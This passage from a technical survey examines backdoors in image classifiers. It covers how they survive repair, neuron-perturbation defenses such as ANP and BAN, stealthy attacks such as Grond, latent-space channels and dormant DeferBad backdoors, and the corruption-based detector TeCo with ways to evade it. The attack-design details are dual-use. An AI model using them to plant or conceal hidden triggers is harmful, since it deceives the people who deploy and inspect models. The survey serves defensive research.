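| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs removed the trigger but left the backdoor in place. However, the guided attack was usually less effective than before the repairs, and it might succeed just as often on a clean model given the same fine-tuning. The limit ε is also uncertain, since the paper gives a default of 32/255 in one place and 8/255 in another. The Input-Aware results suggest that the larger value was used, because targeted PGD at 8/255 succeeded on only 22% of images before any repair.

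They also fine-tuned backdoored models on guided adversarial images with correct labels. Afterward, new guided perturbations at 8/255 still succeeded on 97.2% of images for the CIFAR-10 BadNets model and 34.3% for the Tiny-ImageNet BadNets model. Before the fine-tuning, ordinary targeted PGD had succeeded on 98.2% and 34.5%. The fine-tuning barely changed how easily perturbations reached the target class, which could mean that the backdoor survived or that the models have ordinary adversarial weakness.

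In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that backdoors survive repair. They retrained repaired models on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. After five passes through these images, the trigger worked about 82% to 85% of the time on average in models repaired with two of the strongest methods. Clean models given the same retraining did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired models had evidently kept something that made it quick to relearn.

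Min and colleagues also trained a network to produce perturbations that would restore the trigger's effect without changing the model. At first, the perturbations also fooled a clean model, as ordinary adversarial examples might. The researchers then added a penalty for fooling a model they had repaired using the real trigger. The new perturbations raised the trigger's success rate on other repaired models by 66 percentage points on average, but had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger. They therefore appear to depend on what is left of the backdoor. They work only together with the original trigger, so they are not alternative triggers.

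A result from Min and colleagues seems to conflict with those of Abad and colleagues. Min and colleagues repaired backdoored models by fine-tuning them on images with the real trigger and correct labels, and later retraining meant to restore the backdoor failed. For CIFAR-10 models with a 5% poisoning rate, the trigger's success rate was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the retraining. Abad and colleagues used nearly the same repair but found that guided attacks still often succeeded. However, they computed a new perturbation instead of testing whether the model could relearn the old trigger, and only Min and colleagues included a clean model. The repair may have removed the backdoor but left the ordinary weaknesses that a guided attack can also exploit.

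Later repairs have had mixed success against reactivation. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that its method kept the success rate of reactivated triggers below 50% in half of the traffic-sign scenarios tested. Another repair, SAU, prevented the attacker's label more often but did not restore the correct label much more often, so the perturbations apparently still caused other errors.

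### Who can use the backdoor

Sun and colleagues conclude that a backdoor is not secret, because anyone with access to a poisoned classifier can exploit it. Their experiments support this for patch triggers and for people who have the model's weights. With a few test images and some manual work, such a person can make a patch that causes the model to classify most images as the attacker's class. An attacker, or a company that plants a backdoor for its own purposes, may therefore be giving others the same control.

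An attacker without the original trigger can't use the guided attack of Abad and colleagues, because computing d requires that trigger. They could run targeted PGD instead, but that is also possible on a clean model. The advantage a backdoor can give them is a small patch that works on many images without further computation.

Defenders can also use this weakness, because finding any pattern that activates a backdoor can expose it. In the user study, participants who used smoothed adversarial examples correctly identified 89% of classifiers as clean or poisoned. Those who used ordinary adversarial examples identified 68%, and those who saw only maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction identified 52%. Each group had only five people.

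## Sensitivity of backdoored models to changes in their weights

PGD changes an image while keeping the model fixed, but it is also possible to change the model's weights until it misclassifies unmodified images. If poisoning creates units that can push almost any image into the target class, a small change to those units might activate the backdoor without a trigger.

### Perturbing neurons instead of pixels

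Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, scale each neuron's parameters up or down. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs h, adds a bias b, and passes the result through an activation function σ. An adversarial neuron perturbation multiplies all the neuron's incoming weights w by one factor and its bias by another:

σ( (1 + δ)·⟨w, h⟩ + (1 + ξ)·b )

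Every neuron has its own δ and ξ. The search chooses all of them together to make the average loss on clean images as large as possible:

maximise L( f(x; (1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b), y ), subject to −ε ≤ δ, ξ ≤ ε

Here ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor. The budget ε is relative, so ε = 0.4 lets the weights range from 60% to 140% of their trained values. It is unrelated to pixel limits such as 8/255. Using one factor per neuron keeps the search small, since a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. A neuron perturbation also affects every image, so it is more like a universal perturbation than an ordinary PGD example.

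### Clean images that end up in the target class

Wu and Wang compared three ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10: a clean model, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor. Both backdoors targeted class 0 ("airplane"). They searched for weight changes that cause errors, using 300 PGD steps of size 0.001 and a budget that limited the size of the changes. Larger budgets caused more errors in all three models, but the backdoored models made more errors than the clean one at every budget. The backdoored models classified most of the images they got wrong as "airplane", although none of the images carried a trigger. The clean model misclassified images as other classes, such as class 3 ("cat").

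The class imbalance that BadNets poisoning creates (7,250 training images labelled "airplane" and 4,750 in each other class) might explain this result. To test this, Wu and Wang trained another clean model on a set with the same class sizes, replacing the mislabelled images with extra pictures of airplanes. Its error rate under perturbation was almost the same as that of the original clean model, and it labelled far fewer images "airplane" than the BadNets model did.

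This control rules out class size as the cause, but not the wrong labels, because the extra airplanes were labeled correctly. A model with a SIG backdoor tests whether wrong labels are needed, since SIG changes no labels and so leaves the classes balanced. That model also made more errors than the clean one, mostly by assigning inputs to the target class.

Wu and Wang suggest that backdoor neurons are nearly dormant on clean images, and that scaling up their weights and biases makes them active without the trigger. A theorem in Evans and Tanner (2026), *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, helps to show why two equally accurate models can differ in this way. Let γ be the lead of the correct class's score over the next-highest score, and let Λ limit how fast the scores can change as the weights change. Any weight change that alters the prediction must then have a Euclidean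 length of at least

γ / (√2 · Λ)

If only the final layer changes, Λ is the length of the feature vector that enters it. With a lead of 4 and a feature vector of length 10, the weights must change by at least 4 / (√2 × 10), or about 0.28, to change the prediction. A model can therefore be fragile because its leads are small or because its scores are highly sensitive to its weights. A backdoor neuron with a strong connection to the target class could cause this sensitivity.

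### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang used this sensitivity to design a repair method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP). It requires some clean images but no knowledge of the trigger or target class.

1. **Perturb.** ANP starts from random values of δ and ξ within the budget, takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back to the budget.
2. **Learn a mask.** Each neuron has a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1, and ANP adjusts them to minimise

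   α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second rewards stability under the worst perturbation. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4. After 2,000 rounds of the first two steps, ANP prunes every neuron with a mask below 0.2 by setting its weights to zero. It keeps the biases and does not retrain the model.

A made-up model with two neurons shows how this separates useful neurons from harmful ones. Neuron A responds to frogs, and its output is the frog score. Neuron B responds to the trigger, and the airplane score is five times its output. On a clean picture of a frog, A outputs 2 and B outputs 0.3. Adding the trigger raises B's output to 3. Both biases are zero.

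| Situation | Frog score | Airplane score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | 2 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | Frog |
| Frog with trigger | 2 | 5 × 3 = 15 | Airplane |
| Clean frog, perturbed with ε = 0.4 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 5 × 1.4 × 0.3 = 2.1 | Airplane |
| Clean frog, perturbed, B's mask at 0 | 1.2 | 5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 | Frog |
| Frog with trigger, B pruned | 2 | 0 | Frog |

Lowering B's mask makes the model stable without hurting its performance on clean frogs. Lowering A's mask to 0 would give a clean frog scores of 0 and 1.5, so the first term of the objective prevents this.

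With 500 clean images, ANP reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.97% to 0.45% for BadNets and from 94.26% to 0.28% for SIG. The rate also fell below 1% for Blend and two versions of Input-Aware, and to 3.98% for the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. Clean accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points on average, but by 3.5 points for BadNets. In the Blend model, ANP pruned 233 neurons, about 5% of the total. When Wu and Wang left out the perturbation and learned the masks from clean accuracy alone, no mask came close to zero, so ANP needed the perturbation to identify the neurons to prune.

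Ordinary neurons also become sensitive if the perturbation is strong enough. When ANP was used to repair the Blend model at ε = 0.1, increasing the number of perturbation steps from one to ten cut the trigger's success rate from 65.19% to 0.90%. At ε = 0.4, the same increase raised the success rate from 0.46% to 31.34%. Wu and Wang explain that a strong perturbation makes too many neurons look suspicious for ANP to tell which ones belong to the backdoor.

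Later tests of ANP mostly agree with the original results, with one large exception. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran ANP with its default settings in *BAN*, and several of the same researchers tested it again in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. The table gives the trigger's success rate after ANP on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | Wu and Wang | Xu and colleagues | *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness* |
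|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.45% | 2.13% | 1.06% |
| Blend | 0.46% | 97.24% | 0.33% |
| Input-Aware | 0.88% | 0.44% | 0.71% |
| WaNet | – | 13.84% | 0.49% |

Wu and Wang, like Xu and colleagues, poisoned 5% of the data for Blend and mixed in random noise at a ratio of 0.2, so their attacks hardly differed. The outcome may depend on details of the noise pattern, the training run, or whether a fixed threshold of 0.2 suits the model.

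### Batch normalisation, small networks and few images

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which can cancel a neuron perturbation. Such a layer takes a neuron's values z for a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the perturbation multiplies the neuron's weights and bias by 1.4, the mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor:

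(1.4z − 1.4 · mean) / (1.4 · std) = (z − mean) / std

The perturbation does not change the output, as Wu and Wang themselves pointed out. ANP instead perturbs and masks the learned scale and shift that the layer applies after normalising.

In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) could hardly find a pruning threshold that removed the backdoor from a VGG with six convolutional layers and kept its accuracy high. They explain that pruning at a batch normalisation layer cuts off a whole channel, which in a small network probably also carries information the model needs for clean images. Perturbing the network's neurons didn't clearly expose the target class either.

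They also object that with only ten clean images, the perturbed model's predictions were spread quite evenly over the classes, and ANP no longer removed the backdoor reliably. Wu and Wang had used as few as 50 images, where the trigger's success rate stayed at or below 5.7% but clean accuracy fell to between 86% and 90%. The collapse into the target class therefore depends on the network and on the images used to find the perturbation, so an inspector who doesn't see it can't conclude that the model is clean.

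Chai and Chen's alternative, adversarial weight masking, gives every single weight its own mask between 0 and 1, so it can weaken part of a channel without removing the rest. It also replaces the neuron perturbation with a change Δ to the input, shared by all images:

minimise α · L(f(x; m ⊙ θ), y) + β · max L(f(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ), y) + γ‖m‖₁, subject to ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ

In this formula, γ sets the penalty for keeping weights switched on, and ‖Δ‖₁ is the total size of all pixel changes, so Δ may change a few pixels a lot, as a patch does. Chai and Chen report that the method removes backdoors even in an extreme "one-shot" setting. But the method finds harmful weights through their response to a changed image, so its success is little evidence of how sensitive the model is to weight changes. Clean models are also vulnerable to universal perturbations, and the method may partly be repairing that ordinary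 weakness.

### Neuron noise for detection and repair

ANP repairs a model but does not decide whether it has a backdoor. BAN, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses the same kind of neuron perturbation for both tasks. For CIFAR-10, it finds the perturbation with 30 PGD steps at ε = 0.3. Xu and colleagues found that the result varied a lot between searches, so they added a second step. It learns a mask m over the features g(x) that enter the final layer F:

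minimise L(F(g(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(F(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y) + λ‖m‖₁

The mask keeps a small set of features that lead to the correct answer. BAN then discards those features and uses the perturbed model to classify clean images from the remaining features, where backdoor features should dominate. If the predictions concentrate in one class, BAN reports a backdoor with that class as the target.

Xu and colleagues tested BAN on three architectures, using 20 clean models and 20 models for each of five attacks per architecture. BAN correctly classified 97.22% of the CIFAR-10 models, with no false positives among the 60 clean ones. It did worst on VGG16 models with Blend backdoors, detecting 17 of 20. In a separate test on small fully connected networks, 3,607 of 5,000 clean images ended up in the target class for a BadNets model, compared with 419 for a clean one. The clean model's share is about 8%,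 close to the 10% expected if all classes were equally likely.

BAN repairs a model by fine-tuning it on clean images while also training the perturbed version of the model to classify them correctly. Average trigger success across five attacks fell from 99.32% to 2.21%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same settings left trigger success at 87.81% for BadNets and 99.99% for Blend. These figures cover only the original triggers, and feature-guided attacks still reached the target class on most images in models repaired with BAN.

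### What makes backdoor neurons conspicuous

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness* measures how much each neuron's output changes on average when the trigger is added. In backdoored models, some of the 512 neurons in a late layer changed far more than any did in a clean model. For all ten ordinary attacks in this test, pruning the neurons that changed most removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. A defender couldn't use this method because it requires the trigger, but the results show that these backdoors depend on neurons the model can otherwise do without.

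Xu and colleagues found that backdoor features stood out more in WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP models than in BadNets and Blend models. A faint trigger may need more conspicuous neurons than a visible one because the network has to amplify it more to override the rest of the image.

Weight size also helps identify backdoor filters, but less reliably. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) compared the size of each filter's weights (the weights that produce one channel) with how much the model's loss on clean data rose when that filter was removed. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters whose removal raised the loss by the same amount. But some filters served both the backdoor and ordinary classification, and two advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, produced backdoor filters with smaller weights that were hard to distinguish from redundant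 clean filters.

### Backdoors designed to look ordinary

An attacker who controls training can prevent these conspicuous neurons from forming. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness* introduces Grond, an attack whose trigger is a universal perturbation of at most 8/255, added to training images of the target class. After every epoch, Grond estimates from the weights how strongly each channel could respond to a change in its input. If a channel's estimate is far above the average for its layer, Grond replaces that channel's weights with the layer's mean weights. This forces the backdoor to spread over many neurons.

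At a 5% poisoning rate, Grond's trigger succeeded on 98.04% of images before ANP and 94.01% afterwards. Although the trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation, a test on another architecture, InceptionNeXt, suggests that it would not work on just any model. A fine-tuning repair reduced the same trigger's success to 2.37% when the researchers left out the weight replacement, but success remained at 92.02% when they included it.

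Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, start instead from a direction that the model has already learned. They add a linear layer before the output layer, train the model normally, and find the direction ν that best separates a source class from a target class in that layer's outputs. They keep only the largest entries of ν and multiply the layer's weights W by a matrix that stretches them along it:

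W′ = (M/σ) · W, where M·Mᵀ = σ²I + θ·ν·νᵀ

Here σ² is the variance of the trained weights and θ sets the strength of the backdoor. If the weights were independent, their variance along ν would rise from σ² to σ² + θ and stay the same in other directions. The attacker then merges the layer into the output layer, so the architecture looks unchanged, and optimises a trigger that moves images along ν.

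This trigger made a backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for the clean model. For a vision transformer tested on cars and trucks, the rates were 95% with the backdoor and 91% without it, so there the backdoor added little to an ordinary adversarial attack. Clean accuracy barely changed in the transformers but fell by up to nine points in the ResNets. Eggen and colleagues then added as much random noise to the weights as they could without losing more than 5% of clean accuracy. The trigger still worked on 84% to 93% of images in the CIFAR-10 models and on at least 55% in every model. They did not test ANP. They conjecture that nobody can practically detect the change.

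A backdoor that survives random noise in the model's weights could still be exposed by adversarial noise. It survives random noise if the trigger keeps working after the weights change, as it also does for Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors. To stay hidden under adversarial noise, there must be no small, carefully chosen weight change that makes the model classify clean images as the target class.

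Evans and Tanner study backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model. Low-rank compression keeps the strongest components of a weight matrix and drops the rest. If the correct class leads by 4 and the dropped components contributed 5 to that lead, compression changes the lead to −1 and the prediction changes. Evans and Tanner found that this compression can reliably activate a hidden backdoor in a model that had normal accuracy before, and they derive limits on compression below which the attack can't succeed. These models are extremely sensitive to one particular weight change, which the attacker chose in advance.

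### Whether the sensitivity comes from the backdoor or from the training

For BadNets at least, the same kind of backdoor can be easy or hard to prune, depending on how the attacker trains the model. The most direct evidence is that BadNets and Blend triggers survived ANP much more often when the attacks were combined with Grond's weight replacement than after ordinary training. The improvement was small for WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP, perhaps because faint triggers can't work without prominent features.

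However, a model that resists pruning may still be sensitive to changes in its weights. Suppose we replace neuron B in the invented example with ten neurons that each have a tenth of its effect. A perturbation can scale up all ten at once, so the airplane score still rises to 2.1 and the model still classifies the clean frog as an airplane. But each mask now matters only a tenth as much, and ANP has to find all ten neurons to remove the backdoor. Spreading out a backdoor could therefore defeat ANP without making the model harder to expose by perturbation.

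In a noise test on Grond, changing the batch normalisation parameters by up to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 94.76% to 91.21% for a clean model and from 94.16% to 90.05% for one backdoored with Grond. At 0.5, the clean model's accuracy fell to 82.43%, below the Grond model's 84.30%. Grond therefore seems to be a working backdoor without the extra fragility that Wu and Wang found. But if the noise was random and not chosen to maximise the loss, the test is much weaker than theirs. It also measured only accuracy, not how many clean images moved to the target class. The five detection methods that the researchers ran on Grond did not include BAN, which looks for that movement.

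Pruning can still disable a backdoor written directly into the weights. DFBA edits one neuron in each layer before the output, without any poisoned training. The attack succeeded on 100% of images before ANP and 9.55% afterwards, while clean accuracy stayed at 89%. A single chain of neurons is easy to prune. Sensitivity to weight changes seems to depend more on how few neurons carry the backdoor than on whether it came from poisoned data.

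Even ordinary poisoning may not always concentrate the backdoor in this way. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that over 73% had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that defences often did much worse on harder datasets. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness* gives an example with CLP, which prunes the channels with the highest estimated response to their inputs. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, CLP reduced the WaNet attack's success rate from 99.37% to 2.12%. On an InceptionNeXt trained on 200 ImageNet classes, WaNet still succeeded 99.78% of the time after CLP, although the attacker had done nothing to hide the backdoor in the weights.

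## Behaviour under noise, blur, weather and other distribution shifts

Deployed image classifiers are given pictures altered by fog, sensor noise or JPEG compression far more often than they are subjected to PGD attacks or adversarial changes to their weights. A backdoor might make a model lose more accuracy on such pictures than an otherwise identical clean model. It might also make the model misclassify corrupted pictures as the target class even when they contain no trigger. There is little evidence on either effect, because researchers have mostly measured whether the trigger still works on corrupted pictures.

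### Accuracy on corrupted pictures

On ordinary test images, backdoored models are about as accurate as clean ones. In the 2023 survey by Abad and colleagues, poisoning lowered average accuracy by less than 1% in almost all cases. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) reports an accuracy of 93.7% for a clean ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and between 92.6% and 94.1% for seven backdoored ones. But two models with the same accuracy on ordinary images may differ on noisy ones, because one may rely more on fine detail that noise destroys.

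*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) tested backdoored models on CIFAR-10-C and on Tiny ImageNet-C, the equivalent benchmark for Tiny ImageNet. Its attack, DeferBad, hides the backdoor until somebody updates the model. The attacker first implants the backdoor with 10% poisoned data, then retrains only some of the layers on triggered images with their correct labels. This suppresses the backdoor without removing what the other layers have learned. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 with a BadNets trigger, this retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 97.09% to 0.07%. When a new owner later fine-tunes the model on clean images, this upsets the balance between the layers and the backdoor returns. In the same ResNet18, the success rate rose back to 94.07%.

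The table gives the CIFAR-10 models' accuracy on images without a trigger. Each corruption cell lists accuracy at severities 1, 3 and 5.

| Network and trigger | No corruption | JPEG compression | Gaussian noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, BadNets | 94.9% | 87.1%, 80.5%, 75.6% | 81.0%, 46.8%, 34.3% | 94.0%, 91.9%, 75.4% |
| ResNet18, SSBA | 94.5% | 87.0%, 79.4%, 73.2% | 77.1%, 40.3%, 29.3% | 94.1%, 91.7%, 75.9% |
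| VGG16, BadNets | 90.1% | 83.8%, 78.4%, 74.2% | 77.7%, 54.2%, 43.9% | 87.9%, 83.7%, 61.6% |
| VGG16, SSBA | 91.2% | 85.6%, 80.9%, 77.5% | – | 90.2%, 85.5%, 66.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, BadNets | 91.5% | 83.4%, 76.8%, 71.5% | 68.1%, 34.4%, 27.3% | 90.7%, 86.3%, 66.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, SSBA | 91.0% | 83.3%, 76.4%, 71.6% | 68.0%, 36.5%, 28.8% | 90.1%, 85.7%, 64.3% |

The dash replaces a row of noise results that repeats the ResNet18 figures exactly and is presumably a copying error.

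Heavy noise lowers these models' accuracy by 46 to 65 percentage points, but Shin and Park report no matching clean model, so it is unclear how much of that loss a backdoor caused. Their results only allow a comparison between two backdoors in the same network. The two ResNet18 models are within about half a point of each other under fog, while the BadNets model is 4 to 6.5 points more accurate under noise. With one model per setting, this could be chance. A five-point loss caused by a backdoor under noise would therefore be undetectable from these figures. A fair comparison would also need a clean model that had gone through the same partial retraining used in the concealment step.

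On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of the ResNet18 with a BadNets trigger fell from 59.0% to between 32% and 34% at the mildest severity of all three corruptions. At the highest severity, it was 27.1% under JPEG compression, 7.1% under fog and 2.7% under noise. The losses at the mildest severity were similar even though the corruptions are very different, which suggests that the losses partly have a shared cause, such as how the benchmark's images were prepared.

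These corruptions are all synthetic, so the table may be a poor guide to how a backdoored model would perform on images from a new camera or on another country's road signs.

### Clean pictures that end up in the target class

To find out whether corruption alone can activate a backdoor, researchers would need to compare how many corrupted images without a trigger the backdoored model and an otherwise identical clean model assign to the target class. Accuracy figures provide only indirect evidence, though in one case that evidence is strong.

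The BPP trigger reduces the number of colour levels in a picture, which some image formats also do. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports the accuracy of backdoored CIFAR-10 models after several kinds of image processing. One of these, "color shrink", cut the BPP model's accuracy from 91.9% to 41.7% but left models with two other triggers at about 86%. If colour shrink reduces the number of colour levels, as its name suggests, it probably imitated the trigger and activated the backdoor on clean pictures. Counting how many of the wrong answers matched the backdoor's target would show whether this happened.

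Lens distortion could activate a warp backdoor such as WaNet's in the same way, although the randomly warped images in WaNet's training data should make this less likely. None of the usual corruptions obviously resembles a BadNets patch.

Shin and Park's dormant models, tested before any fine-tuning, are a more ambiguous case. In the dormant ResNet18, the BadNets trigger sent 0.46% of uncorrupted Tiny ImageNet images to the target class, close to the 0.5% that an even split across 200 classes would give. On foggy images, the rate rose to 11.5%, 18.4% and 21.0% at severities 1, 3 and 5. For an EfficientNet with an SSBA trigger, the rate rose from 0.26% to between 9% and 18%, while both VGG16 models stayed below 1.5%.

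All of those pictures carried the trigger, so fog may have partly undone the concealment. Alternatively, the models may have assigned foggy pictures to that class with or without a trigger. The ResNet18 classified only 7.1% of the foggiest pictures correctly, and a model that fails so often may assign many unrelated pictures to the same few classes. But poor accuracy alone doesn't explain the result. Under Gaussian noise, the share of pictures the same model assigned to that class fell from 6.3% at severity 1 to 0.45% at severity 5, although its accuracy dropped to 2.7%.

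In the dormant CIFAR-10 models, by contrast, the share of triggered pictures classified as the target class never rose above about 1.6% under any corruption. Under the heaviest noise, the ResNet18 with a BadNets trigger misclassified about 66% of clean pictures. If triggered pictures had the same error rate and the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 7% would land in the target class, but only 0.09% did. The concealment training probably taught the model to put triggered pictures in any class except the target. Results from a dormant backdoor are therefore a poor guide to how corruption affects a model with an active one.

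### Triggers on corrupted pictures

Two kinds of test get mixed up here. In one, the researcher adds the trigger and then corrupts the whole picture, which damages the trigger too, as happens when a camera photographs a sticker through fog. In the other, the researcher adds the trigger to a picture that is already corrupted, as an attacker might do with a digital file, so the trigger stays intact.

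Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, corrupted CIFAR-10 images that already carried a trigger patch. They compared an ordinary BadNets model with one using their method, GRASP. Besides the usual poisoned images, GRASP adds some with a noisy version of the trigger and the *correct* label, so that the backdoor responds only to patterns close to the original trigger. BELT restricts the backdoor in the same way. The table gives the attack success rate for two ResNet-101 models.

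| Backdoor and corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, brightness | 91.2% | 88.7% | 85.6% | 81.0% | 74.6% |
| GRASP, brightness | 90.0% | 88.2% | 84.9% | 78.7% | 69.2% |
| BadNets, contrast | 70.0% | 55.2% | 16.8% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| GRASP, contrast | 76.6% | 59.4% | 33.2% | 16.9% | 13.6% |
| BadNets, JPEG | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.2% | 44.3% | 39.2% |
| GRASP, JPEG | 69.4% | 64.1% | 60.1% | 50.9% | 42.5% |

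Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards the image's average brightness, which turns a vivid patch into a faint grey one. Raising the brightness lightens the patch and background together, so most of the difference between them remains. This would explain why the BadNets trigger still worked on three quarters of the brightest images but almost never at the lowest contrast.

GRASP did about as well as BadNets under brightness and JPEG changes and up to 16 points better under low contrast. This is more surprising, because a backdoor that tolerates less variation in its trigger should fail sooner when corruption distorts the trigger. Training against random noise on a patch may not affect how the backdoor responds to a uniform loss of contrast, which is a different distortion. The result could also be due to chance, since there was only one model of each kind.

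Triggers that cover the whole picture vary even more. The next table gives CIFAR-10 success rates from *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. LF is a low-frequency trigger, a smooth pattern without fine detail. Affine changes are geometric changes such as rotation and scaling.

| Trigger | Unaltered | JPEG | Smoothing | Colour shift | Colour shrink | Affine |
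|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 76.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 78.9% | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| LF | 86.1% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 89.5% |
| SIG | 80.4% | 89.8% | 70.1% | 74.3% | 66.0% | 60.0% |

JPEG compression and smoothing both remove fine detail. BPP's trigger disappears because it depends on small differences between neighbouring colour values, while the smooth LF pattern remains. JPEG compression made SIG more effective, perhaps because it removed more of the evidence for the correct class than of SIG's broad ripple. But the effect doesn't depend only on the trigger's shape. On CIFAR-100, colour shrink cut LF's success rate from 38.9% to 3.2%, while JPEG compression raised it to 54.1%.

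### Rises in success after fine-tuning on corrupted images

Shin and Park report much larger increases. After fine-tuning, the trigger's success rate for their VGG16 with an SSBA backdoor was 48.54% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and up to 99.76% on corrupted ones. They attribute the higher figure to Gaussian noise in the text, but it comes from their results for fog at severity 5. Before fine-tuning, the trigger succeeded on 0.60% of ordinary pictures and 1.10% of the foggy ones.

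The two figures also come from different fine-tuned models. Shin and Park got 48.54% after fine-tuning the dormant model on data that included 5,000 new images from the original distribution, and 99.76% after fine-tuning it on foggy images. The comparison therefore measures how well each kind of fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor, not how fog affects a trigger in a fixed model. CIFAR-10-C images come already corrupted, so the researchers probably added the triggers afterwards, leaving the triggers themselves uncorrupted.

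The table gives the success rates after fine-tuning, with all corruptions at severity 5.

| CIFAR-10 model | Ordinary images | Fog | JPEG compression | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, BadNets | 94.1% | 79.7% | 76.7% | 64.5% |
| ResNet18, SSBA | 84.7% | 90.2% | 75.3% | 91.8% |
| VGG16, BadNets | 93.2% | 54.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| VGG16, SSBA | 48.5% | 99.8% | 99.0% | – |
| EfficientNet-B0, BadNets | 86.1% | 30.2% | 42.4% | 31.5% |
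| EfficientNet-B0, SSBA | 58.2% | 37.7% | 68.2% | 67.5% |

Attack success was higher with corrupted images than with ordinary ones in 7 of the 17 cases and lower in the other 10. The results were more extreme on Tiny ImageNet. In a ResNet18, the BadNets trigger's success rate was 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and as high as 97.4% after fine-tuning on JPEG-compressed images. In a VGG16, it fell from 27.0% to zero under every corruption tested.

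Shin and Park suggest that the backdoor may benefit from certain robust properties of the model. A simpler possibility is that adapting to corrupted images requires larger changes to the weights, which disturb the backdoor's concealment more. In some networks, those changes may also erase the backdoor. Either way, a company that adapts a bought model to foggy roads could activate a backdoor that its inspection had missed.

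### Detecting triggers by their uneven robustness

If a trigger withstands some corruptions and fails under others, a defender can look for that pattern. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test called TeCo in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. TeCo needs only the labels the model returns, not its weights or any clean data.

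TeCo takes one incoming picture and applies each of the 15 standard corruptions at severity 1, then 2, and so on up to 5. For each corruption, it records the severity at which the predicted label first changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers, and TeCo flags the picture if the score exceeds a threshold. An invented example with five corruptions shows the calculation:

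| Corruption | Clean frog: label first changes at | Frog with trigger: label first changes at |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 6 (never) |
| Motion blur | 4 | 6 (never) |
| Brightness | 4 | 6 (never) |
| JPEG compression | 3 | 2 |
| Contrast | 3 | 1 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 2.23 |

With a threshold of 1, TeCo accepts the clean frog and flags the one with the trigger. The score measures how much robustness varies across corruptions, not how fragile it is overall. A trigger that survived every corruption (scoring six each time) or failed at severity 1 every time would therefore have a standard deviation of zero and pass as clean.

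Liu and colleagues tested TeCo against seven attacks on five datasets and four architectures. Its average AUC for telling triggered images from clean ones was 0.943. With a fixed threshold of 1, which a defender could set without any data, it classified about 79% of images correctly. Detection depended heavily on the variety of corruptions. The average AUC was 0.780 with only the three noise corruptions and 0.536, barely better than guessing, with only the digital ones. Dropping the noise group from the full set reduced the average to 0.771, while dropping any other group left it above 0.92.

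TeCo clearly fails in some settings. Its AUC was 0.682 for BadNets in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and averaged 0.775 for all-to-all backdoors on traffic signs. It is also slow, since it may need 75 extra predictions for each image.

An attacker who controls training can try to make the model respond to corruption in the same way on triggered and clean images. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the two responses. With BadNets, the smallest penalty weight they tried lowered the AUC from 0.911 to 0.675, but the trigger's success rate also fell from 95% to 30%. With SSBA, the AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the success rate fell only from 97.2% to 91.7% and clean accuracy from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same attack did not work on GTSRB or CIFAR-100, where the AUC stayed at about 0.91.

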